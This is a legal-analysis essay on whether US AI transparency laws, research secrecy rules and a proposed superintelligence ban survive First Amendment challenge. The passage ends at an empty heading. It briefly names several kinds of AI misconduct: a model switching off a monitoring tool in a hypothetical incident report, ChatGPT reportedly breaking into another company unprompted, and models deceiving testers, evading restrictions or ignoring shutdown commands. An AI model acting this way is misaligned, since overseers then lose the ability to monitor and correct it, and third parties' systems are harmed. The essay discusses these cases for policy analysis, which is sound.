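A legislature can require a developer to publish what it knows about its model's dangers without restricting the model's release. California did this in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a year after Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. SB 53 requires developers to write down how they handle the worst risks and post the document online. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The objection to these laws is that they force companies to speak against their will, since they don't limit what people can use or read.

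### What the four laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large frontier developer, meaning one above set levels of revenue and training computation, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the chance that a model used internally will evade oversight. The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines by much the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

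A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Much of the report covers routine facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Some information goes only to the government. Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and outsiders cannot obtain these reports under the public records law. The California Legislature also lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from their public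 documents, provided they describe what they removed and why.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on the same day, requires almost anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data sets used to train it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law covers models released since 2022 but has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would probably rely on its general unfair-competition law.

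New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), developers must publish a framework, update it every year, and issue a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. Whistleblower protections and a state disclosure requirement start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*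 (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These laws call for different kinds of statements. A developer states a fact when it gives the size of its training data, and makes a prediction when it writes that its new model is unlikely to help a terrorist. It makes a promise when its framework says it will test every model before release, and under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks that promise. An incident report to the Office of Emergency Services may contain all three kinds, but the public does not see it.

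### Three tests for compelled disclosure

Governments have long required businesses to disclose facts, such as a food's ingredients or a listed company's accounts. Courts judge such rules by one of three tests, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on which test a court uses.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but not that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information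 if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

*Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set a form of intermediate scrutiny for other commercial speech. New York had barred an electric utility from advertising to promote electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it, but found the ban too broad because it also covered advertisements for efficient equipment. A state defending a disclosure law under this test must show that the law directly advances its purpose and demands no more than necessary.

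Strict scrutiny applies when the required speech is not commercial. The Supreme Court's standard example of commercial speech is a proposal to make a sale. Lower courts have extended the category to information that helps people decide whether to buy, but they disagree about how far it reaches. Some judges apply *Zauderer* to all factual product disclosures, while a minority would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements.

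*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made disclosure laws harder to defend. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice advertised the state's services instead of the centre's own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. The majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". Defenders of AI disclosure laws can cite this passage, though AI risk reports are too new to count as long accepted.

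The Ninth Circuit took the reasoning further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes the California law at issue. It made large social media companies report how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar subjects, and how much content they had flagged in each category. The trial judge had treated the required disclosures as commercial facts. The appeals court held that they were probably not commercial speech, because the state's categories forced each company to take positions on fiercely debated topics, and it applied strict scrutiny. But the judges suggested that a state could require a platform to disclose its existing moderation policies. This is important for SB 53, which requires developers to describe their own policies.

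A required warning can also fail in court when scientists dispute the risk. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley, California, rule requiring phone shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It later struck down California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, whose risks scientists dispute. According to a summary of the ruling in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, the state had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making sellers deliver it. A law requiring every chatbot to warn that it "may help users build weapons" would be open to the same objection. SB 53 does not prescribe such a warning, and a company that thinks the danger is remote may say so.

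The First Amendment can apply even when a law requires a company to send a report only to officials. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. The attorney general could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court applied strict scrutiny anyway, because the law required businesses to give opinions about what content is harmful.

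### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, filed its challenge to AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out three arguments. xAI said that the law compelled it to speak and discriminated by viewpoint, that publishing its trade secrets would destroy its property, and that the statute was unconstitutionally vague.

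To support its speech claim, xAI cited a legislative analysis that mentioned exposing training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It argued that California was trying to change the output of xAI's models by putting pressure on their training data, and it later made a similar accusation against Colorado. It also argued that exemptions for uses such as national defence and aircraft operation made the law content-based. Sokhansanj considers the exemption argument weak because the exemptions depend on a system's purpose, not on any opinion it expresses.

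On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his decision at length. He found that the required speech was probably commercial, because it helps people compare models before they use one. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data, which is not a political concern. Users are also entitled to avoid a model because they think its data lean left or right. The remark about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill. The statute itself does not require developers to disclose bias, or let the state penalise them for the data they chose.

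Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter test than California wanted. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI therefore had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

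The vagueness claim also failed. The phrase "high-level summary" may be unclear on its own, but a list of topics follows it. xAI claimed the word "dataset" was unclear, yet used it without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Because xAI had challenged the law only as it applied to itself, it could not rely on uncertainties that other developers might face.

OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures by January, and Sokhansanj found both rather general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal a trade secret. Their generality could also weaken the state's case under *Central Hudson*, because summaries too general to help competitors may not help customers either. California will need evidence that someone uses these documents to choose a model.

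On appeal, the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a supporting brief on 22 July 2026. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about these systems, and that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that make accurate information about commercial products more available. The brief shows that some supporters of free expression do not see disclosure laws as a threat to it, since readers have an interest in the information too.

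Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed another brief with almost 30 co-signatories, including First Amendment scholars, child-safety groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It cited public pressure to regulate AI as proof of the state's interest. This is weak evidence, because popular demand for a law doesn't show that the law works. LASST's lawyer, Ben Rashkovich, made a better point to Transformer. If companies keep asking for injunctions, disclosure rules may stop and start unpredictably while models improve, and the public will miss information when it needs it.

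Only a Ninth Circuit ruling that applied strict scrutiny to requirements to disclose plain facts about a product would come close to ending AI transparency laws, which Transformer's title suggests the case could do. Such a ruling would put SB 53 in serious danger, and New York and Illinois would face similar suits, although it would not bind federal courts there. A decision for xAI on trade secrets would do less damage, because SB 53 lets companies redact them. Rashkovich and a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation both expect xAI to lose. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December.

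### The climate decision

Nine days before that argument, another panel of the same court decided a climate disclosure case that bears directly on AI disclosure. The case concerned two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers about 2,675.

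The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing mainly that the laws made companies take part in a political argument on the state's terms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported them, said that a business would have to either "parrot the State's views on climate change" or explain why it disagreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that even the emissions figures were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Supporters of the laws answered that investors need the information and that the laws do not stop anyone from speaking. A supporting brief in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* denied that the laws force companies to give an opinion on climate change.

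On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly agreed with each side. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, dissented in part. The decision concerns only whether California may enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues, so the trial court could still reach different conclusions after seeing more evidence.

Reporting may go ahead for emissions from sources that a company owns or controls (Scope 1) and from the electricity, heating and cooling that it buys (Scope 2). The majority considered the figures commercial speech because they are facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. "Emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", it wrote (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). No company had to accept blame or endorse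 the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* was the right test, and found that the rule probably passed. It relied on studies finding that mandatory reporting of this kind had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

Indirect (Scope 3) emissions come from suppliers, customers and others the company does not control. The majority held that reporting on so many other people's conduct was not commercial speech and that requiring it probably failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the practical objection that a company would have to collect figures from everyone it deals with or estimate them from industry averages. Neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates.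 California had also offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The majority found all of the financial-risk law probably unconstitutional. The law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and said California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

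Three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit must follow the court's published decisions, so the climate ruling will weigh heavily in *xAI v. Bonta* unless a larger panel rehears it. The ruling helps California on most of AB 2013's topics, since the size and sources of a data set are historical facts about the developer's own work. It is less helpful on copyright, because a company that has copied billions of web pages may not know which of them are protected and would have to rely on estimates about other people's property, much as companies do when reporting Scope 3 emissions.

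### A sample safety framework

No court has applied the climate decision to SB 53. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that "a committee of five executives approves each release" and that "two outside laboratories tested our last model for help with biological weapons". Both are factual statements about the company's own operations, as Scope 1 figures are. The state would still have to show a link to a commercial transaction. It could argue that a hospital choosing a model or an investor worried about lawsuits would want this information. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold the requirement.

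The accompanying transparency report might say that "in our tests, the model completed 6 of 20 stages of a simulated attack on a company network". Choosing the test involves judgement, as does choosing how to count emissions, but the result is a measurement of the company's own product. A requirement to publish it would probably also survive a free expression challenge.

A developer's threshold might read, "We treat a model as high-risk when it gives a person with a biology degree substantial help in producing a listed pathogen." For a company that already uses this rule, the sentence describes existing policy, which the *X Corp.* judges suggested a state may require a business to disclose. But SB 53 makes a company with no such rule write one, about a danger that the state has defined. Some developers think that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated, and they could argue that the law forces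 them to organise a public document around someone else's worry. California could answer that it is requiring a safety plan. Federal law has long made chemical plants prepare plans that include a worst-case accident, and nobody takes the plant's owner to be expressing a political opinion. This is a good answer if the court regards catastrophic AI risk as an engineering question, but a weaker one if the court regards the subject as politically contested, as it did climate risk.

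The statement hardest to defend in court is a forecast, such as "we consider it unlikely that anyone will use this model to cause mass casualties". It resembles the predictions required by SB 261, and it depends partly on what malicious strangers will do, which the developer can measure no better than a company can measure its suppliers' emissions. Unlike those predictions, the forecast would be based on the developer's tests of its own model rather than on guesses about legislation or public opinion. A court might therefore treat it as commercial speech, but the state should expect strict scrutiny.

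A legal requirement to state a value judgement, such as "the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk", would be even harder to defend. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. It does not explicitly require them to state that judgement, and a company could comply by describing its procedure. Officials who demanded the judgement itself would make the law more vulnerable to legal challenge for little benefit.

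The climate case has little bearing on promises. SB 261 required companies to report the measures they had adopted against climate risk, and that requirement was blocked with the rest of the law, but reporting a measure did not commit a company to keeping it. If a developer promises in its framework, "We will not release a high-risk model until its safeguards have withstood 500 hours of attack by testers," and then breaks its word, California can penalise it for the release. The developer might call that a restriction on publishing the model, but it wrote the rule itself and may amend it, so long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The more likely harm is that frameworks become less useful, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make vague ones.

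An incident report to the Office of Emergency Services might read, "On 4 May a model in internal use switched off a monitoring tool." This is a fact, and keeping the report secret spares the company public embarrassment. But Judge Bernal treated disclosure as commercial speech because it helps customers choose, and a report they never see cannot do that. California would have to defend the duty as ordinary regulatory reporting, like an airline's accident reports. It should have a good chance, since the court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* objected to compelled opinions about harmful content and this report need not contain any.

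If a court applied strict scrutiny to the forecasts, the state would easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties, but it would have more difficulty showing that publication prevents them. The panel in the climate case had studies showing that emissions fell after direct reporting, while California has no comparable record for a framework law less than a year old. The state has a better argument on less restrictive alternatives than it had in the climate case, because it can estimate a company's emissions from outside but cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Regulating the danger directly, by limiting the release of models, would also raise another speech claim from developers, whereas a limit on carbon dioxide would not restrict speech.

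Legislators could avoid most of the risk by asking for test results, methods and existing procedures, and letting readers draw their own conclusions. Sokhansanj and Arnold give similar advice. The public would lose the developers' own view of the danger, and the people who built a model are often best placed to judge how worrying it is. But a forecast that a company writes under its lawyers' supervision and the threat of a penalty is not very informative, and outside experts can make their own from good test data.

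### The federal order

President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The order does not specify which disclosures would violate the First Amendment. A president cannot repeal a state statute or settle a constitutional question by order, so its main effect on SB 53 and similar laws is to make it more likely that the federal government will sue or join a company's lawsuit.

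The same order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. A bipartisan group of House members has proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure rules for training data. Either measure would spare companies from having to comply with several states' laws, but the free speech objection would remain. The First Amendment limits federal agencies as much as it limits California, so xAI could bring the same compelled-speech claim against a federal rule.

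## Bans and secrecy rules for AI research

Disclosure laws make developers publish what they know about their models' dangers. Some people worried about the same dangers want governments to stop research that would make models more powerful, or at least keep the results secret.

Suppose a computer scientist at the biologist's university thinks of a training method that would produce equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. A research ban could forbid her to test it. A secrecy law could allow the test but forbid her to publish the results. An export control could require a licence before she explained her unfinished work to a doctoral student from China. Each would slow the method's spread, but a court would treat them very differently.

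### Experiments and papers

American law treats a paper as speech but generally treats an experiment as conduct. Governments do not have to satisfy strict scrutiny when they license work with radioactive material or limit what scientists may do to animals and human volunteers. An experiment can hurt someone even if the researcher never tells anyone about it, but a paper can do harm only after somebody reads it and decides to act, which gives other people time to respond.

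Conduct does not become speech just because its purpose is to learn something. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the State Department refused to validate the passport of an American who wanted to visit Cuba to see conditions there. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal as a limit on action, and remarked that the right to speak does not include an "unrestrained right to gather information". The Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects a scientific experiment.

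Researchers who have overturned bans on experiments have tended to win on grounds other than free expression. Arizona once made "experimentation" on fetal tissue from abortions a crime. People with Parkinson's disease who hoped for tissue transplants challenged the law alongside doctors. In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2000), the Ninth Circuit struck it down as too vague because a doctor could not tell where treatment ended and experimentation began.

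AI research fits this division less neatly than medicine does. A computer scientist's experiment may consist of writing a short program and running it, and she could do some of the mathematics on paper. The Sixth Circuit has held that the First Amendment protects source code, so a ban that stopped her from writing the program would restrict speech. A ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power would be much easier to defend, since she could still write down and discuss the idea.

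The government's reason for a ban could also matter. Officials who stop a training run because the model might break into other computers are preventing a hazard, but if they stop it so that nobody learns whether the method works, they are suppressing information before it exists. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977 that the state may regulate a scientist's methods but needs a far stronger reason to forbid a line of inquiry. Courts have not adopted his rule, but the Supreme Court's decision against Minnesota's tax on newspaper ink gives it some support, because a government can restrict speech by restricting what people need to produce it.

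### A nuclear model for AI secrets

The American precedent for secret science is the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946. Most classification rules cover information that the government produces or controls, but the Act also covers ideas developed privately. Lawyers call information about the design of nuclear weapons "born secret" because the Act makes it "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never seen a classified document.

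Mark and Scher describe an AI version in which Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify particular kinds of research, even when done outside government. Anyone who published such research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They argue that approving finished models would not be enough if the knowledge needed to build dangerous ones were freely available.

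The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back knowledge once it is public. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led an effort among scientists to withhold results that could help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished report showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history quoted by Mark and Scher, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Publishing the American figure might have corrected their mistake.

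That episode is good evidence that secrecy can work, but weaker evidence for a secrecy law. The physicists acted voluntarily, as AI companies do when they keep their training methods as trade secrets, so the First Amendment did not apply. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that the basic science behind the bomb was already public and that secrecy may have only indirectly helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that knows how a bomb works still has to produce uranium or plutonium for it.

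AI has no ingredient as scarce as fissile material. Someone who read about the computer scientist's method could use it on chips that companies around the world already own, so publishing it might spread a dangerous ability faster than publishing a bomb design would. But the method might be simple enough to explain in a conversation, and another laboratory might soon find it independently. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger in one respect for AI than for nuclear research, but secrecy is probably less likely to work.

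Enforcement would also be awkward. Mark and Scher note that the government rarely prosecutes leaks, because a trial may expose more secrets, and that agencies prefer to discipline the employee. Even when a leak includes nuclear data, prosecutors tend to rely on espionage law. An agency can revoke an employee's security clearance or enforce a signed secrecy agreement. The computer scientist might have neither, so the government could stop her paper only by threatening prosecution or asking a judge for an order.

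### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam, which the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The Nixon administration obtained a temporary court order that stopped the series after three instalments. Within days the *Washington Post* was publishing extracts too. The Supreme Court heard the case, *New York Times v. United States*, on 26 June and ruled four days later, six to three, that the government had not justified a restraint. Mark and Scher point out that classification did not by itself stop the newspapers, and the government had to ask a court to enforce it.

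Mark and Scher take from this case the test that a court may block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They present this as the Court's own standard, but the phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. The Court's opinion was only a few paragraphs long, and each of the nine justices also wrote separately. Some of the majority would have allowed even fewer restraints. Others, including White, stressed that Congress had not authorised courts to block publication in this way, so a statute on AI secrets would at least remove that objection.

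Eight years later the government had such a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without scientific training or a security clearance, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". When the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy, officials replied that parts of it were restricted data, and the government sued under the Act.

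In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb would take a large industrial effort, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, and he relied on the Act's express power to stop disclosures. He found that the government had met Stewart's test, and reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine might lead to a nuclear war that would end everyone's right to publish.

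The order lasted about six months. During the litigation, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described what he knew about the bomb's design in a letter to a senator. On 16 September the Madison *Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

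No appeals court ruled on Judge Warren's decision, so it isn't binding precedent. The Supreme Court has never considered whether the government may treat privately produced knowledge as "born secret". Defenders of AI secrecy can cite the case to show that a judge will restrain publication when he believes the danger is great enough. Critics can reply that the order gave the article far more publicity than the magazine could have, and encouraged outsiders to reconstruct the secret.

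### What the government would have to prove

Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing an AI classification scheme might lead to classic prior restraints, which courts allow only on hard evidence. They are right about orders that block a paper before publication. A criminal penalty imposed after publication would not technically be a prior restraint, but the government would ordinarily have to satisfy strict scrutiny because the penalty would punish people for the subject of their own research. Either way, a scheme that covered ordinary university research would be difficult to defend.

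By 1979 the government had tested many hydrogen bombs, so everyone knew what they could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint to prevent a speculative harm, even an existential one. The evidence of danger has grown since then. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that AI agents have hacked companies and government websites, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company in July without being told to. These incidents show that today's systems can cause real damage, but not that publishing any particular paper would.

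To stop the computer scientist's paper, the government would have to argue that someone would read it and use the method to train a more powerful model, that the model would be dangerous, and that nobody would contain it. The damage might be irreparable, but it would hardly be direct or immediate. The government would have a stronger argument against a paper containing working instructions for a specific attack on a power grid through a flaw its operators had not yet fixed. A court could also limit an order against that paper to the weeks or months needed for repairs.

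A general secrecy scheme might also make AI less safe. In 1975 an accident at a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad revealed dangerous features of the design. Soviet authorities did not properly share the lessons with operators elsewhere, and the same features contributed to the Chernobyl disaster eleven years later. An AI developer that could not read about another laboratory's near-disaster might repeat it.

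Research that makes models safer is also hard to separate from research that makes them more dangerous. For example, researchers found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave maliciously in general. An official reviewing their paper before publication could have seen it as instructions for making a malicious model and classified it, and developers would not have learned of the risk.

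If AI research were classified, approved researchers could still share results with one another, which would preserve some scrutiny. But many people who do AI research in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a security clearance. Approved researchers might also depend on the goodwill of the agency or company whose claims they were checking. A short list of classified subjects, with an expiry date for each restriction and quick access to a judge, would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

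### The superintelligence ban bill

Some legislators would rather ban the development of the most dangerous AI systems than keep the methods secret. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

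The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short official summary of the bill. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. News reports described the first threshold as *exceeding* human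 ability, but the word "match" matters considerably because some current models already match skilled people at a wide variety of mental work.

The bill also covers systems that have not reached either threshold. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and deployment would include use inside a company.

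People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason reports that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

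### Whether the bill covers today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. Its main evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they announced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helps with the research.

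A defence lawyer could read the research trait more narrowly. Automating "the process" of AI research might mean doing all of it without people, not just writing code or running experiments for them. Judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and a press release is not part of the statute. This reading would not help much with the other traits, because models have already broken into computers and researchers have repeatedly observed them deceiving people in tests. Reason is therefore probably right about the leading general-purpose models, although its headline is too broad if "today's AI" includes spam filters and programs that read X-rays.

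Casar had partly answered this criticism in September. According to Roll Call, he said that the pause would not affect some AI systems and that he hoped AI would bring "medical breakthroughs". Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. The sponsors therefore seem to expect companies to repair some existing models rather than destroy them all. But a company would seem to violate a ban on possession while it repaired a model, unless the law gave it time to comply. The sponsors might also say that the bill is meant to cover today's most dangerous models.

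The sponsors mention no exception for science, medicine or education in their summary. A hospital's diagnostic program would not need one if it lacked the banned traits, but safety researchers might. They sometimes train a small model to deceive people to test ways of detecting the deception, and the bill would appear to make that model illegal. A professor who downloaded an existing model to study its deceptive behavior could be guilty of possession. Because the penalties depend on knowledge of the risk, a laboratory might even avoid testing for a trait it did not want to find. An exception for supervised research would solve most of these problems without weakening the ban much.

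The ban on development is easier to defend on free speech grounds than a secrecy law, because the computer scientist could still publish her method. Mark and Scher warn that if courts hold that the First Amendment protects AI models, a ban on developing them would come close to a classic prior restraint. If courts instead treat training as conduct, the government would need much less justification. Vagueness is the more immediate problem. Nobody knows which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably demand a clearer definition than the one that failed in the Arizona case. The list of six traits helps only if each has a measurable threshold.

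Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who back the bill, but reports that it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but the bill will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason objects that the current bill uses that term only once and never defines it. A narrower bill could correct this by regulating large training runs that AI systems direct, which would leave university seminars and most academic experiments alone.

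In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### Treaty limits on algorithms

A national ban would not bind laboratories abroad, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the United States to seek such an agreement. Most proposals for one focus on computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use.

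A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, a method that needed only a tenth of the computation would let a laboratory just below the limit build a model that used to require ten times as much. For this reason, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict both large training runs and research into more capable or efficient AI. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in a book that year that it should be illegal to continue publishing research into more powerful AI techniques.

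Their reasoning is sound if one accepts that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that a pause would have to last for decades. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of such weapons but encourages countries to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. A treaty on algorithms would go further and forbid a large part of an academic field, including work aimed at cheaper translation or better weather forecasts. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because a mathematician working on banned algorithms at a laptop looks like one working on anything else.

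The United States could not avoid the First Amendment by signing a treaty. Washington, D.C., once banned signs near an embassy that would bring its government into disrepute. The city defended the ban by citing the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). An American law that carried out the treaty's limits on computing power would have a good chance of surviving, but one that carried out its limits on publication would face the same tests as a domestic secrecy law. Evidence that other countries were complying might help the government show that the restriction would work.

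European governments would have to justify limits on AI research under the EU Charter's protection of scientific research, and most would also have to justify them under the UN covenant. Both allow restrictions for safety. A government could more easily show the need for a limit on giant training runs than for a ban on publishing a field's results.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

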